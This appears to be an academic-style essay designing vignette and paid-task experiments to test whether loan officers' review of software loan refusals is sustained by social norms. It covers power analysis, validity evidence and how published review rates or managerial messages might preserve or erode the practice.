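The closest model is *Let's (not) get together!*, a survey about social distancing in Mexico. Respondents read about Mariana, who had been following the pandemic guidelines until a friend invited her and 20 others to an indoor birthday party. The survey varied whether her friends thought it right or wrong to attend, and whether most of them or only a few would go. This two-by-two design gives four versions of the story, and there was also a control condition.

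The design needs one change for sign-off. Mariana's friends either approved or disapproved of going, whereas officers who see no duty to read the files rarely think it wrong to read them. The vignettes should therefore compare colleagues who think an officer ought to review the files with colleagues who think it is up to her.

### The lender and the four versions

Every officer in the experiment reads the same opening:

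> Marlow is a consumer lender. Its software assesses every application and can send out a refusal without anyone's approval. Nadia is a loan officer there. Before a refusal goes out, she can open the applicant's file and change the decision, or let the refusal go out. The law allows Marlow to refuse loans with or without an officer's review. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, Marlow bears the cost, and nobody can sue or discipline an officer over it. In every 100 refusals, opening the files corrects 2 mistakes and causes none. The software hasn't changed for two years. Opening a file takes 15 minutes of working time, which Nadia has. Her job and pay don't depend on how many files she opens. The other officers can see which files she has opened, but her managers can't.

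The researcher then assigns each officer at random to one of four endings:

1. *Most review, and most think one should.* "Nadia knows that 34 of the 40 other officers open the file before most refusals. In an anonymous survey, 34 of the 40 said that an officer ought to open it because it is the right thing to do. The other 6 said that it was up to the officer."
2. *Most review, but few think one should.* "Nadia knows that 34 of the 40 other officers open the file before most refusals. In an anonymous survey, 6 of the 40 said that an officer ought to open it because it is the right thing to do. The other 34 said that it was up to the officer."
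3. *Few review, but most think one should.* "Nadia knows that 6 of the 40 other officers open the file before most refusals. In an anonymous survey, 34 of the 40 said that an officer ought to open it because it is the right thing to do. The other 6 said that it was up to the officer."
4. *Few review, and few think one should.* "Nadia knows that 6 of the 40 other officers open the file before most refusals. In an anonymous survey, 6 of the 40 said that an officer ought to open it because it is the right thing to do. The other 34 said that it was up to the officer."

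The numbers are the same for conduct and opinion so that neither piece of news is stronger. The endings also avoid linking the two facts with "and" or "but", as the Mexican survey did, because "but" suggests that the combination is odd. For half of the officers, the survey result should come before the news about conduct.

A fifth group could read the opening alone. Their answers would show what officers assume about an unfamiliar lender, making it easier to tell which of the four versions is closest to normal.

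### What the controls exclude

If officers read only that their colleagues had stopped opening files, they could infer many different reasons. Each fixed sentence in the opening is meant to rule out one of them.

| What the opening holds constant | Conclusion it should block | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | "They review because they have to" | Obedience to law |
| Liability | "A court would compare me with them" | Fear of blame |
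| Accuracy | "They stopped because the software got better" | Belief that review reduces errors |
| Review time | "They stopped because the files got longer" | Effort |
| Job and pay | "They review to keep their jobs" | Self-interest |

These sentences make each reason to review equally strong in all four versions, without removing any. An officer who would open the file to correct 2 mistakes in 100 will open it whichever ending she reads, so officers like her raise all four percentages without changing the differences between them. The same is true of officers with a moral conviction or a dislike of machine judgement, because random assignment should spread them evenly across the versions.

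The accuracy figure could have been zero, but then officers might wonder why anyone at Marlow bothers to open a file. People can stop following a norm when it seems pointless, so the experiment would miss a norm that people do follow in real banks, where review does some good.

Legal duty needs particular care because the experiments on legal limits suggest that officers who suspected review was compulsory would also expect more disapproval for skipping it. Lane and colleagues mention laboratory studies in which a rule kept affecting people after the experimenter had lifted it. An officer whose own bank requires review may similarly still feel bound when she reads about Marlow. The researcher should ask each officer about her employer's rules and check whether the results differ for officers whose employers require review.

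The sentence about visibility says that colleagues, but not managers, can see the opened files. It is there to allow social pressure without involving managers, not to rule out a rival explanation. A later experiment could make the files private and measure how much of the effect remains.

### The same experiment for a recruiter, a physician and a caseworker

It isn't enough to replace "loan" with "job" or "prescription", because the controls fail in different places.

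A recruiter would decide whether to open an application that the software had ranked too low for an interview. The sentence about the software's accuracy is hard to write, because employers almost never learn how the people they rejected would have done. The story could say that the company once interviewed a random sample of rejected applicants and found 2 good candidates in every 100. It should also make clear whether the 40 people are other recruiters or hiring managers, whose opinions may carry more weight. *The application of factorial surveys to study recruiters' hiring intentions* (Gutfleisch, Samuel and Sacchi, 2021) discusses a proposal to make such stories realistic by basing them on current vacancies and showing them to the recruiters responsible for filling those vacancies.

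In the vignette, a physician would decide whether to check a patient's record before the AI renews a prescription. The text has to say how serious the AI's mistakes are, because two mistakes in 100 could mean two late refills or two deaths. Liability is harder to hold constant, because a doctor may assume that a court will ask what other doctors do. The story would have to say that the company has accepted all liability by contract, whatever other doctors do. Another risk is that 95 percent of physicians may say they would check the record in every version, leaving little room for expectations to make a difference. A routine case, such as the tenth renewal for a patient whose condition hasn't changed in years, would help.

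In the vignette, a caseworker would decide whether to read a claimant's file before a benefit stops. If there is a backlog, she could skip the file out of concern for the claimants who are waiting, so the vignette should say that reading it delays nobody else's payment. It should also say that claimants can appeal whether or not anyone read their file, because otherwise caseworkers may think of their own review as claimants' only protection.

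The sentence about the law has to be believable where the respondents work. British loan officers and recruiters can easily accept that software may refuse a loan or reject an applicant on its own. Their German counterparts know that Article 22 generally forbids this, so for them Marlow would have to be in another country.

### Choosing what to measure

The obvious outcome to measure is the officer's own choice: "If you were in Nadia's position, would you open this file or let the refusal go?" This comes closest to the preference that Bicchieri's theory is about, but it also encourages officers to give the answer that sounds respectable.

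Asking officers what Nadia will do is less embarrassing than asking what they would do themselves, but officers can predict that Nadia will follow the crowd and still believe that they wouldn't. Their predictions show how much they think other people's opinions influence behaviour, and they could be wrong. If the two questions give similar results, the researcher can be more confident in both. If only the predictions about Nadia differ across the four versions, officers may be hiding their own conformity or exaggerating everyone else's.

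The best outcome to measure is an act that requires officers to give something up. Suppose the researcher pays officers £60 to deal with six old refusals from a real lender, with the names removed. They can confirm a refusal in a few seconds or spend ten minutes on the file, and they may leave as soon as they have finished. An officer who reads all six files gives up an hour of free time for no extra pay. The lender could promise to write to any applicant whose refusal an officer overturns, so that careful reading can help an applicant.

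In this version, the information about colleagues has to be true. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri describes how to influence people's expectations by telling them what participants in an earlier experiment did. The researcher could run several small groups first, then tell some officers about a group in which eight of ten people read most of their files, and others about a group in which only two did. She could report those groups' opinions in the same way, provided the groups included all four combinations of behavior and opinion.

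Counting the files also shows differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer misses. Bicchieri borrows a model from Jackson (1965) that plots how much approval people expect for each amount of a behaviour. In her example, a man with $10 thinks his friends would find him selfish if he gave a beggar less than $4 and foolish if he gave more than $7. Similarly, officers might think that colleagues expect them to read two or three doubtful files and would laugh at anyone who read all six.

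Paid sessions are expensive, so it makes sense to run the vignette on a large sample and the paid task on a smaller one.

### The regression

Let *E* be 1 if the officer read that most colleagues review and 0 if she read that few do. Let *N* be 1 if she read that most think one should review and 0 if few do. The outcome is 1 if she would open the file and 0 if she wouldn't. The researcher then estimates

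*review = b₀ + b₁E + b₂N + b₃(E × N) + error*

Here *b₀* is the share who review when neither expectation holds, *b₁* is the effect of common practice alone, and *b₂* is the effect of approval alone. The interaction, *b₃*, is the extra effect of having both. Suppose 25 percent of officers would open the file in the version where few review and few think one should. The share rises to 40 percent with common practice alone, 35 percent with approval alone, and 75 percent with both. Then *b₀* is 25 points, *b₁* is 15, *b₂* is 10 and *b₃* is 75 − 25 − 15 − 10 = 25.

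*b₁* is the effect of practice only where few people approve, though it is easily misread as the overall effect. Where most approve, practice raises review by 15 + 25 = 40 points, so the main effect, the average over both conditions, is 27.5 points.

The researcher should also decide in advance to measure effects in percentage points, because someone who tried both percentage points and odds could report whichever result suited her. Suppose that information about what others do raised the rate of review from 10 to 20 percent where few people approve of reviewing, and from 40 to 60 percent where most do. The second increase is ten percentage points larger, which is an interaction. But the odds of reviewing are multiplied by 2.25 in both cases, so a logistic regression, which works with odds, would find no interaction.

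### How many officers the experiment needs

By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5 percent level. This requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone would move the estimate. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent test, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.)

When about half of people say yes, each answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To estimate a main effect with *n* officers, the researcher compares one half of the sample with the other, so the standard error is

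*√(0.25 / (n/2) + 0.25 / (n/2)) = 1/√n*

For a ten-point effect, 0.10 must equal 2.8/√*n*. This gives *n* = 784, or 196 officers for each version.

A ten-point interaction could mean that common practice raises review by 15 points where most people approve and by only 5 where few do. Estimating it takes all four versions separately, each with a quarter of the officers:

*√(4 × 0.25 / (n/4)) = 2/√n*

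That is twice the standard error of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many officers. The experiment now needs 3,136 officers, or 784 for each version.

Recruiting enough loan officers would be hard. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got complete answers from 16 percent of the German employers they contacted. At that rate, the researcher would have to invite 4,900 officers to test the main effect and 19,600 to test the interaction.

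A strong social norm would produce an interaction much larger than ten points. If 40 percent of officers would review only when both expectations hold, the interaction is 40 points, and a total of 196 officers would be enough to detect it. A ten-point interaction means that the norm determines whether one officer in ten reviews. A small study that finds no interaction can therefore rule out a strong norm but not a modest one.

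Detecting a ten-point difference between two of the versions, such as the two in which most approve, takes 392 officers per version, or 1,568 across all four. With 784 in total, such a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Since the diagnosis often depends on these comparisons, 1,568 is a sensible compromise if the budget allows.

### Four possible results

The percentages in this table are invented. They show how many officers would open the file in each version.

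| Diagnosis | Most review, most think one should | Most review, few think one should | Few review, most think one should | Few review, few think one should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional preference | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Descriptive norm | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Social norm | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixed population | 75 | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Real results would be untidier. With 196 officers per version, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

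If 70 percent of officers would open the file in every version, their choice doesn't seem to depend on these colleagues. They may be acting from conviction, habit, concern about the 2 mistakes in 100, or a dislike of machine judgement, and the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. The result could also be the same in every version because officers didn't believe the story, skimmed it, or care about the opinion of somebody outside Marlow. The lack of difference is therefore good evidence against a norm only if the officers can correctly recall the details about Nadia's colleagues in their version.

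In the second row, only what colleagues do matters, not what they think. This supports a descriptive norm, but officers could be copying their colleagues for different reasons. Bicchieri distinguishes informational influence, where people treat others' conduct as evidence about what works, from normative influence, where they want to fit in or be liked. The accuracy sentence should have weakened informational influence, though officers may trust 34 colleagues more than a sentence about an audit.

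The third row shows the pattern that Bicchieri's definition predicts. Forty percent of officers would review only if most colleagues do so and most think one should, 30 percent would review anyway, and 30 percent never would. Whether 40 percent is enough to call the rule a social norm is a matter of judgement, because the definition requires only a "sufficiently large" share. The result shows that officers would follow a norm under the right conditions, but it doesn't show that one operates in any actual bank. Finding out whether those conditions exist would require a survey of what officers expect of their real colleagues. The second version may also have puzzled some officers, who could have imagined that 34 people who read files without thinking they ought to must be obeying an unwritten order.

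The mixed result is probably the most realistic, and the hardest to interpret. Two quite different offices could produce exactly the same four figures.

| Percentage of officers who would review | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever others do or think | 25 | 25 |
| If most others review | 15 | 5 |
| If most others think one should | 10 | 0 |
| Only if both are true | 25 | 35 |
| If either is true | 0 | 10 |
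| Never | 25 | 25 |

In both offices, the interaction is 25 points. It equals the share of people who need both expectations minus the share for whom either is enough, so it understates the share of norm followers in Office B by ten points. A larger sample would not help, because the researcher needs to know how the same person answers different versions of the vignette.

*Why people follow rules* asked participants whether they would obey a costly rule depending on how many others obeyed it, and depending on how many disapproved of breaking it. Their answers separate unconditional rule-followers and rule-breakers from people with a threshold. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* used a similar technique, the strategy method, in which people state in advance how much they would contribute to a common cause under various conditions. In the paid task,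 an officer could say how many files she would read for each of the four combinations of conduct and opinion, and the researcher would hold her to the answer for her assigned group.

Showing every officer all four versions also reduces the number of officers needed. Officers who say yes to one version tend to say yes to the others, and these differences between officers cancel out when each officer is compared with herself. If the correlation between any two of an officer's answers is 0.5, detecting a ten-point interaction takes 392 officers instead of 3,136. But anyone who reads all four versions can see what the study is about.

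### Disbelief, guessing and other failures

A loan officer may refuse to believe that 34 of 40 colleagues think one ought to read the files when only 6 do it. If a fifth of the officers disregard these numbers for this reason, a true ten-point effect shrinks to eight points, and the sample needed to detect it grows from 784 to 1,225. A pilot study can show which combinations people find absurd, and less extreme numbers such as 28 and 12 may be easier to believe. The main analysis should include all officers, even those who say afterwards that they didn't believe the story, because if the third version is the least believable, dropping them would leave that group with more trusting people than the others.

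Officers may also guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it. Guessing is harder for an officer who sees only one version, because she doesn't know what the others read. The researcher can mix the two facts in with ordinary details about Marlow and ask at the end what the officer thought the study was about. If each officer sees all four versions, the researcher should randomise their order and can analyse the first answers separately, since an effect that appears only in later answers looks like a response to the experiment itself.

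The controls may fail even if officers believe the whole story. *Information equivalence* is the requirement that a treatment change only the belief it is supposed to change. Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, applies it to studies that use applicants' names to signal ethnicity, since a name can also suggest age, class or religion. Telling officers whether colleagues review files can also change what they believe about the software. After officers have chosen, they should estimate how many mistakes Nadia would correct in 100 files and how likely she is to get into trouble for skipping one. If the average estimate of mistakes is 2 when most colleagues review and 1 when few do, some of the effect attributed to colleagues' practice may come from beliefs about the software's accuracy.

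One remedy is to vary the stated number of mistakes that review corrects as well, telling some officers none, others 2, and others 10. Suppose that increasing the number from 2 to 10 raises review by 8 points. Each additional mistake then raises review by about a point, so a difference of one mistake in officers' estimates could hardly explain a 20-point effect of practice. This assumes that each mistake has the same effect, which is only roughly true.

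### Whether vignette answers match real decisions

Finally, an officer who says she would spend 15 minutes on a file might spend less in practice. Vignettes were originally a tool for studying judgements, but Forster and Neugebauer report that 45 percent of the 441 experiments reviewed in Treischl and Wolbring (2022), *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, aimed to approximate behaviour. Treischl and Wolbring list whether vignettes can predict behaviour as an unresolved question.

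The most encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet about each applicant, with details such as age, education and country of origin. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed 1,979 citizens of those municipalities the same kinds of details about invented applicants and compared what influenced their answers with what had influenced the votes.

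In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. No other factor had nearly as large an effect. The best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked respondents to accept or reject each, reproduced this gap almost exactly. Across 21 effects, its estimates differed from the real ones by 2 points on average and by 9 at most.

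Describing one applicant at a time in a short paragraph worked less well, although this format was closest to the real leaflets. Responses showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that respondents weren't paying much attention. In that format, 72 percent of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56 percent when applicants appeared in pairs.

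When students and university staff completed a paired version that forced them to choose one applicant, their answers differed from the real votes by up to 28 points. The main sample's answers to the same version were much closer. Even the best design underestimated the share of applicants who failed, predicting 21 percent when the actual figure was 37 percent. Students therefore can't stand in for loan officers, and if 70 percent of officers say they would open the file, the researcher shouldn't expect 70 percent to do so at work.

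The story about Nadia is a single paragraph-style vignette, the format that did worst at detecting the main influence on Swiss voters. Showing two lenders side by side would be more engaging but would reveal the hypothesis. A compromise is to keep one lender and show two refused applicants in a table, one just below the software's cutoff and one far below it. The officer decides whether to open each file. She can compare the two applicants, while what she knows about Nadia's colleagues stays the same.

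Forster and Neugebauer's study is much less encouraging and concerns a decision closer to sign-off. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge similar profiles in a survey, and 480 completed it. When responding to the applications, employers were 7 percentage points less likely to invite applicants with Turkish names than those with German names. In the survey the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

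The survey results were also wrong on a harmless subject, so employers hiding their prejudice probably doesn't explain all the errors. Applicants who had dropped out of college did no worse than others in real life, but 5 points worse in the survey. Looking only at the employers who seemed most honest, or who took most time over their answers, didn't bring the results any closer to reality.

Pickett objects that the two halves of the study weren't comparable. The survey used different names and photographs, and included applicants with much better and much worse grades than those in the real applications. By his count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles matched the real applications in grades, social background and education. The employers also knew the researchers could identify them.

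In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) say that a survey can never be identical to real life, because people always know they are taking part in one. Controlling for the names and photographs in the survey didn't change their results. They accept that vignettes may work better for low-stakes decisions, and still recommend them for studying normative judgements.

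Pickett is right that the two experiments measured slightly different things, and it is unfair to conclude from them that vignettes can never be used to study hiring. But he doesn't show that a wider range of grades would eliminate a 7-point penalty. His point about anonymity is more convincing, and it is a problem for the study of sign-off, because an officer who knows a researcher is reading her answers has an obvious reason to say she would open the file.

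The disagreement between the Swiss and German results may fit a wider pattern. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 studies that compared vignettes with observed behaviour. Vignettes often identified the right causes when acting demanded little or norms were weak, though they overstated how often people would act. When norms were strong and acting demanded a lot, as in hiring and regulatory compliance, vignettes were wrong about both the causes and how often people acted.

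If a strong norm of review exists, a vignette is therefore least reliable where the researcher most needs it. Reading one file takes fifteen minutes of paid time, which is a smaller sacrifice than hiring the wrong apprentice, but an officer with 30 refusals waiting would need seven and a half hours to read them all. The vignette is better suited to identifying which expectations matter than to predicting how many officers will read the files. Even its findings about expectations need support from the paid task, in which 200 officers would be enough to detect a main effect of about 20 percentage points on whether they open a given file.

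Banks that log which files officers open could also tell some officers, truthfully, how many of their colleagues read the files. But if officers have been overestimating that number, the news might lead some of them to stop reading, which would harm real applicants. Using old refusals that a lender has agreed to reconsider would avoid this problem, because an applicant whose file nobody opens is no worse off than before.

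## When people still approve of sign-off but expect others to drop it

A bank may find that nearly all its officers believe in human review but, from logs of which files they open, that few still do it. If the bank tells them this, each officer will expect her colleagues to approve of review (high normative expectations) but will expect few of them to do it (low empirical expectations). A Utah physician is in much the same position if her licensing board tells her that renewals need reassessment and the state tells her that many doctors skim them.

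If review is a social norm or a descriptive norm for the officer, she will stop reviewing, even though her own opinion of review and her beliefs about her colleagues' opinions have not changed. She will continue if she reviews out of moral conviction, or if she cares only about what her colleagues approve of, not what they do. If most officers cared only about approval, Bicchieri's definition would not fit review.

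### Which expectation prevails

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tested both expectations in the Dictator Game, in which one player, the dictator, divides the money. They pushed dictators' expectations towards either fairness or selfishness, both about what other dictators did and about what other dictators thought one ought to do. When the two expectations conflicted, what a dictator expected others to do predicted her own choice. After accounting for that, her beliefs about what others considered right had no significant effect. The effect may have been small rather than absent, but the result gives a bank little reason to hope that approval alone will keep its officers reading before they sign off.

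Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, suggest that people obey a social norm partly because they expect trouble if they break it, and that they expect less trouble when many others are breaking it too. For example, a sign that forbids littering does little to stop people in a place full of garbage.

*The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation* (Kölle and Quercia, 2021) found a similar gap between opinion and conduct in a game where four players each had 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and shared it equally, so each token contributed returned half a token to the giver and two tokens to the group in total. Sixty-four students in Cologne played the game. Another 179 rated how appropriate each contribution was, using Krupka and Weber's matching method, and guessed what the players had done.

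When players had to decide without knowing what the others would give, the raters thought it most appropriate to give all 20 tokens. But they expected players to give only 10.3 on average, and the players gave 9.6.

Players also said how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. Seventy-two percent gave more when others gave more, and 19 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. The ratings also changed. The table shows them on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate).

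| What the others gave on average | Giving nothing | Giving 5 tokens | Giving all 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | −0.79 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0 tokens | 0.78 | −0.07 | −0.54 |
| 5 tokens | −0.66 | 0.86 | −0.51 |
| 20 tokens | −0.91 | −0.80 | 0.91 |

The raters thought giving everything was the best thing to do when nobody knew what the others would give, but rather inappropriate when the others were known to have given little. Approval of sign-off may therefore not last when few officers practise it. Officers can agree that everyone ought to read every file as long as they don't know how many do, but they may stop thinking that anybody owes a review when a low figure comes out. However, the raters may have disliked a player giving more than the others because this enriches people who gave less. An officer who reads more files than her colleagues mostly benefits the applicants, so her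 colleagues have less reason to object.

Kölle and Quercia conclude that opinions about what is appropriate predict conduct only when people also expect others to act on them. Their statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They estimated the weight players put on the ratings at 2.54 when players knew what others gave and −0.05 when they didn't. But the second estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6, so it is only just compatible with the first. In that version of the game, giving more always cost money and nearly always earned a better rating, so it is hard to separate the influence of money from that of the ratings. The gap between the 20 tokens people approved of and the 9.6 players gave is better evidence.

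### How violations spread

These experiments each took place at a single moment, but a practice such as review would decline over months. Bicchieri and Dimant describe an experiment they ran with Gächter and Nosenzo to study this kind of decline. Each participant started with the same sum of money as a charity and could give the charity some of her money, take some of the charity's, or leave the split alone. A separate check showed that people generally expected and approved of giving, and of not taking. Participants made the decision once alone, then joined groups and made it 19 more times.

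In some groups, participants could see what the other members had done in every round. This eroded the norm, because participants reacted to members who took from the charity but not to those who gave. In other groups, they could also see how each member had answered a question about the success of a Philadelphia sports team. If all members had given the same answer, participants responded to giving as well as taking, and donations ended up roughly where they had started. Groups with mixed answers showed no such benefit.

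The charity in Kölle and Quercia's game resembles a refused applicant more than the other players do, because it loses money through a decision it has no part in. Loan officers may also see more bad examples than good ones, because colleagues can easily notice someone clearing 40 refusals in ten minutes but can't easily tell when someone is reading carefully. The finding about sports fans suggests that a close team may resist bad examples better than a group of strangers, although sharing an opinion about a sports team is a poor proxy for years of working together.

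People can also lower their expectations without seeing anybody misbehave. In an experiment that Bicchieri and Dimant ran with Sonderegger, participants were asked whether most earlier participants had lied about a die roll. Some knew that they would soon roll a die themselves and could gain by lying. Of these, 62.8 percent thought that most people had lied, compared with 47.2 percent of those who didn't know. They also lied more often (38.7 against 28.8 percent). Knowing about the opportunity made no clear difference when the question was whether most people *approved* of lying. An officer with 30 refusals waiting on a Friday afternoon might likewise persuade herself that nobody reads them any more, while still believing that everyone thinks officers should.

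### From shared money to loan files

A loan officer is paid to read files, so skipping them is a failure to do her job, whereas a dictator who keeps the experimenter's money is only being ungenerous. She has trained for the work and may think that skipping it makes her bad at it. She will also see her colleagues again the next day. These differences could keep her reading files even after a decline in others' compliance that would have changed a dictator's mind. But she must find the time every day, while a dictator makes one choice in a few minutes, and neglect may be easier to fall into gradually.

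In the charity experiment, some participants could also see exactly what the other members of their group had done. Officers usually have to guess, and they may overestimate how diligent their colleagues are, like the recruiters in the invented survey.

Some evidence comes from professionals at work. Bicchieri and Dimant cite a 2016 study by Hallsworth and others of British general practitioners who prescribed many antibiotics. Doctors who were told that they prescribed more than 80 percent of other practitioners in their area did reduced their prescriptions significantly. News about colleagues can therefore change a professional decision that affects somebody else. But the doctors may have treated the comparison as evidence about good medicine or as a sign that somebody was watching, and they weren't facing a conflict between what colleagues did and what colleagues approved of. It is still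 reasonable to expect that news of colleagues widely neglecting review would weaken it, even among officers who approve of review. A bank can't estimate from the games or the prescribing study how many officers would stop reviewing.

### One hundred officers who all approve

The number depends on how the officers' thresholds are distributed. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who all think that officers should read the file before approving a refusal, and who all know that the others agree. They differ only in what share of their colleagues they must expect to read the file before they will read it themselves. Thirty read it regardless, 40 read it if they expect at least 60 percent of their colleagues to, and 30 read it if they expect at least 80 percent to. At first they all expect nearly everyone to read the file, so all 100 do.

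Then a rumour lowers their expectations. The table compares a fall to 75 percent with a fall to 55 percent.

| | Expected practice falls to 75% | Expected practice falls to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who read regardless | 30 | 30 |
| Officers who need at least 60% | 40 | 0 |
| Officers who need at least 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Total who now read | 70 | 30 |
| Total after everyone learns the new figure | 70 | 30 |

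If officers expect 75 percent to read, only the 30 most demanding stop. The others learn that 70 percent still read, which is enough for the 40 who need 60 percent, so the rate stays at 70 percent. If officers expect 55 percent to read, those 40 stop as well. They then learn that only 30 percent read, which confirms their decision. The rumour was false when it started, but fewer officers now read than it claimed, even though none of them has changed her mind about whether review is right.

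The number of officers in this office who read can settle at 100, 70 or 30. If it is at 30, a speech about the value of review won't help, because everyone already agrees that review is valuable. For the number to rise, officers would have to expect at least 60 percent of the office to read. The bank could require everyone to read for a month and publish how many did. When the requirement ended, all 100 would continue if they took the figure as a sign of what their colleagues would do unprompted. If they attributed it to the requirement, the number would return to 30.

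The example assumes that approval, thresholds and workload never change, that everyone hears the same news, and that expectations then match actual practice. Relaxing these assumptions can change the outcome a good deal:

- *Not everyone hears the rumour.* Suppose only half of each group hears that practice has fallen to 55 percent. Twenty of the 40 stop and 15 of the 30 stop, leaving 65 readers. When everyone learns this figure, the 20 return, and the office settles at 70 instead of 30.
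- *A few officers have slightly higher thresholds.* Suppose that 11 of the 40 need 72 percent rather than 60. After a fall to 75 percent, 70 officers still read. But when they learn that the figure is 70, the 11 stop, leaving 59. That is just too few for the other 29, who stop too, and the office falls to 30.
- *Beliefs don't follow practice.* Reading is hard to see, so officers might go on expecting 75 percent long after the true figure has changed. A mistake like this can protect review for years, until somebody publishes the log.

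A manager would never know the thresholds this precisely, so she can't predict where her own office will settle. But she can know that a small piece of news may have a large effect, even after a long period of stability.

### What could preserve or end review

Four measures might affect whether officers keep reading. The table shows what each diagnosis implies about them.

| Why officers review | Publishing review rates | Stating that colleagues approve | Repealing a legal duty | Showing that review corrects no errors |
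|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | Preserves review if rates are high, may end it if they are low | Helps if officers had underestimated approval and expect enough others to review | May lower both expectations | Little direct effect, but approval may fade |
| Descriptive norm | Preserves review if rates are high, may end it if they are low | Little effect | May lower expected practice | Little direct effect |
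| Moral conviction | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, unless review also harms applicants |
| Legal duty | Little effect | Little effect | Ends review | Little effect until the law changes |
| Fear of liability | Low rates may end review, if courts go by common practice | Little effect | Little effect if officers can still be blamed | May end review, if it also removes the blame |
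| Belief that review reduces errors | Low rates may suggest that the software has improved | Little effect | Little effect | Ends review |
| Habit | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect unless the routine changes | Little effect unless the routine changes |

Real offices contain several kinds of officer, and what one kind does can affect the others. Suppose that 15 of the 30 officers who read regardless do so only because the law requires it, and the law is repealed. If all 100 officers had been reading, the other 85 still have enough fellow readers to continue. If the office had already settled at 70 readers, only 55 remain. The 40 who need 60 percent then stop, leaving 15. The bank therefore loses 55 readers, although the law directly motivated only 15. Accuracy data would have the same effect if those 15 officers had been reading only to catch errors.

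A new duty could have the opposite effect, by getting more officers to read the files until they expect it of one another. This would work only if somebody could check that they were reading, because an officer can't tell from 100 signatures how many of her colleagues read the files.

Published rates also have to be put where people will see them. A Dictator Game experiment summarised in *Decision-making for a social world* found that most dictators looked at information about others' conduct or opinions when it was free, but more than 80 percent wouldn't pay even a very small amount for it. Officers are unlikely to search a dashboard for their team's figures, so a line on the screen where they approve refusals would reach more of them.

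### Messages that backfire

Bicchieri and Dimant use the term *norm-nudge* for a message that tries to change behaviour by creating or changing expectations about other people. Such messages can work well. Bicchieri and Dimant cite a 2011 study by Allcott in which American households received mail comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The households cut their use by as much as they would have if the price had risen by 11 to 20 percent.

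A message that laments bad behaviour can spread it. Suppose 70 of the 100 officers still read their files, and a worried manager writes: "Too many of us have stopped reading files before we refuse people. This has to change." She means to remind officers of a duty they already accept, but she also tells them that many colleagues have stopped. If they guess that half have, the 40 officers who read files only when they expect at least 60 percent of their colleagues to do so will stop too. She could truthfully write instead, "Seventy of your 100 colleagues read the file before every refusal last month," which would give those 40 officers a reason to continue.

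A message can imply neglect without mentioning it. Bicchieri and Dimant discuss teacher absence, which surveys put at 25 percent on a given day in India and 19 percent in Bangladesh. Telling teachers that they ought to improve their attendance suggests that many stay away. Where teachers underestimate attendance, telling them that at least three quarters of their colleagues turn up should be more effective.

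Telling people that others approve of a behavior carries a similar risk, because they don't readily infer that others act on that approval. In a follow-up to the die experiment, participants who learned that most people had not lied estimated that 77 percent disapproved of lying, while those who learned that most people disapproved of lying estimated that only 48 percent had been honest. If loan officers reason the same way, telling them that "most of your colleagues think refusals deserve a proper look" may leave them expecting fewer than half to give one, well below the 60 percent that many of them need. A bank with a high review rate should therefore publish the rate and let officers infer the approval.

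The effect of moral appeals may also wear off. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, showed players in a contribution game a message based on either the golden rule or utilitarian philosophy. These players contributed significantly more than those who saw no message, but only for a time.

Vague wording about what most people do gives people an excuse not to comply. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a Trust Game experiment in which an investor sent money to a second player, the amount tripled, and the second player decided how much to send back. Some of these players learned that most people in an earlier survey had returned at least half of the transferred amount, and also faced a small penalty for returning less. When the investor had sent everything, so that returning half was expensive, this combination reduced what they returned. The researchers think the players assumed that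 people in the survey had received less and could comply cheaply. An officer with a long queue could similarly assume that "most officers read their files" describes quieter branches, so the bank should specify her own team or officers with the same caseload.

Telling people the average can also lead the most conscientious to do less. Bicchieri and Dimant cite a study by Schultz and others in which households that used less electricity than average increased their use after learning the average. Adding a smiling face to show approval prevented this. Similarly, an officer who reads every file may start reading fewer if she learns that the typical officer reads six in ten, unless she is also told that her colleagues approve of reading them all.

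These messages work only if officers believe them. A manager who announces a false rate of 90 percent might revive review for a while, but she would be deceiving her staff, and officers who checked the log could stop believing her announcements. If the true rate is low, she would do better to reduce the workload or require reading for a time, then publish the rate once it has risen.

### Ending a useless review and keeping a useful one

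None of this shows that a bank ought to preserve review, since a social norm can keep people doing something that helps nobody.

If review corrects nothing, the case for ending it is strong. At 15 minutes a file, reading 1,000 refusals takes 250 hours. At an invented cost of £30 an hour, the bank spends £7,500 to make applicants wait longer for the same answer. The signature may also make faulty software look safe and shift the blame to the officer, as Green warned could happen in government. The bank could instead spend the 250 hours on appeals, or on phoning applicants whose documents the software couldn't read.

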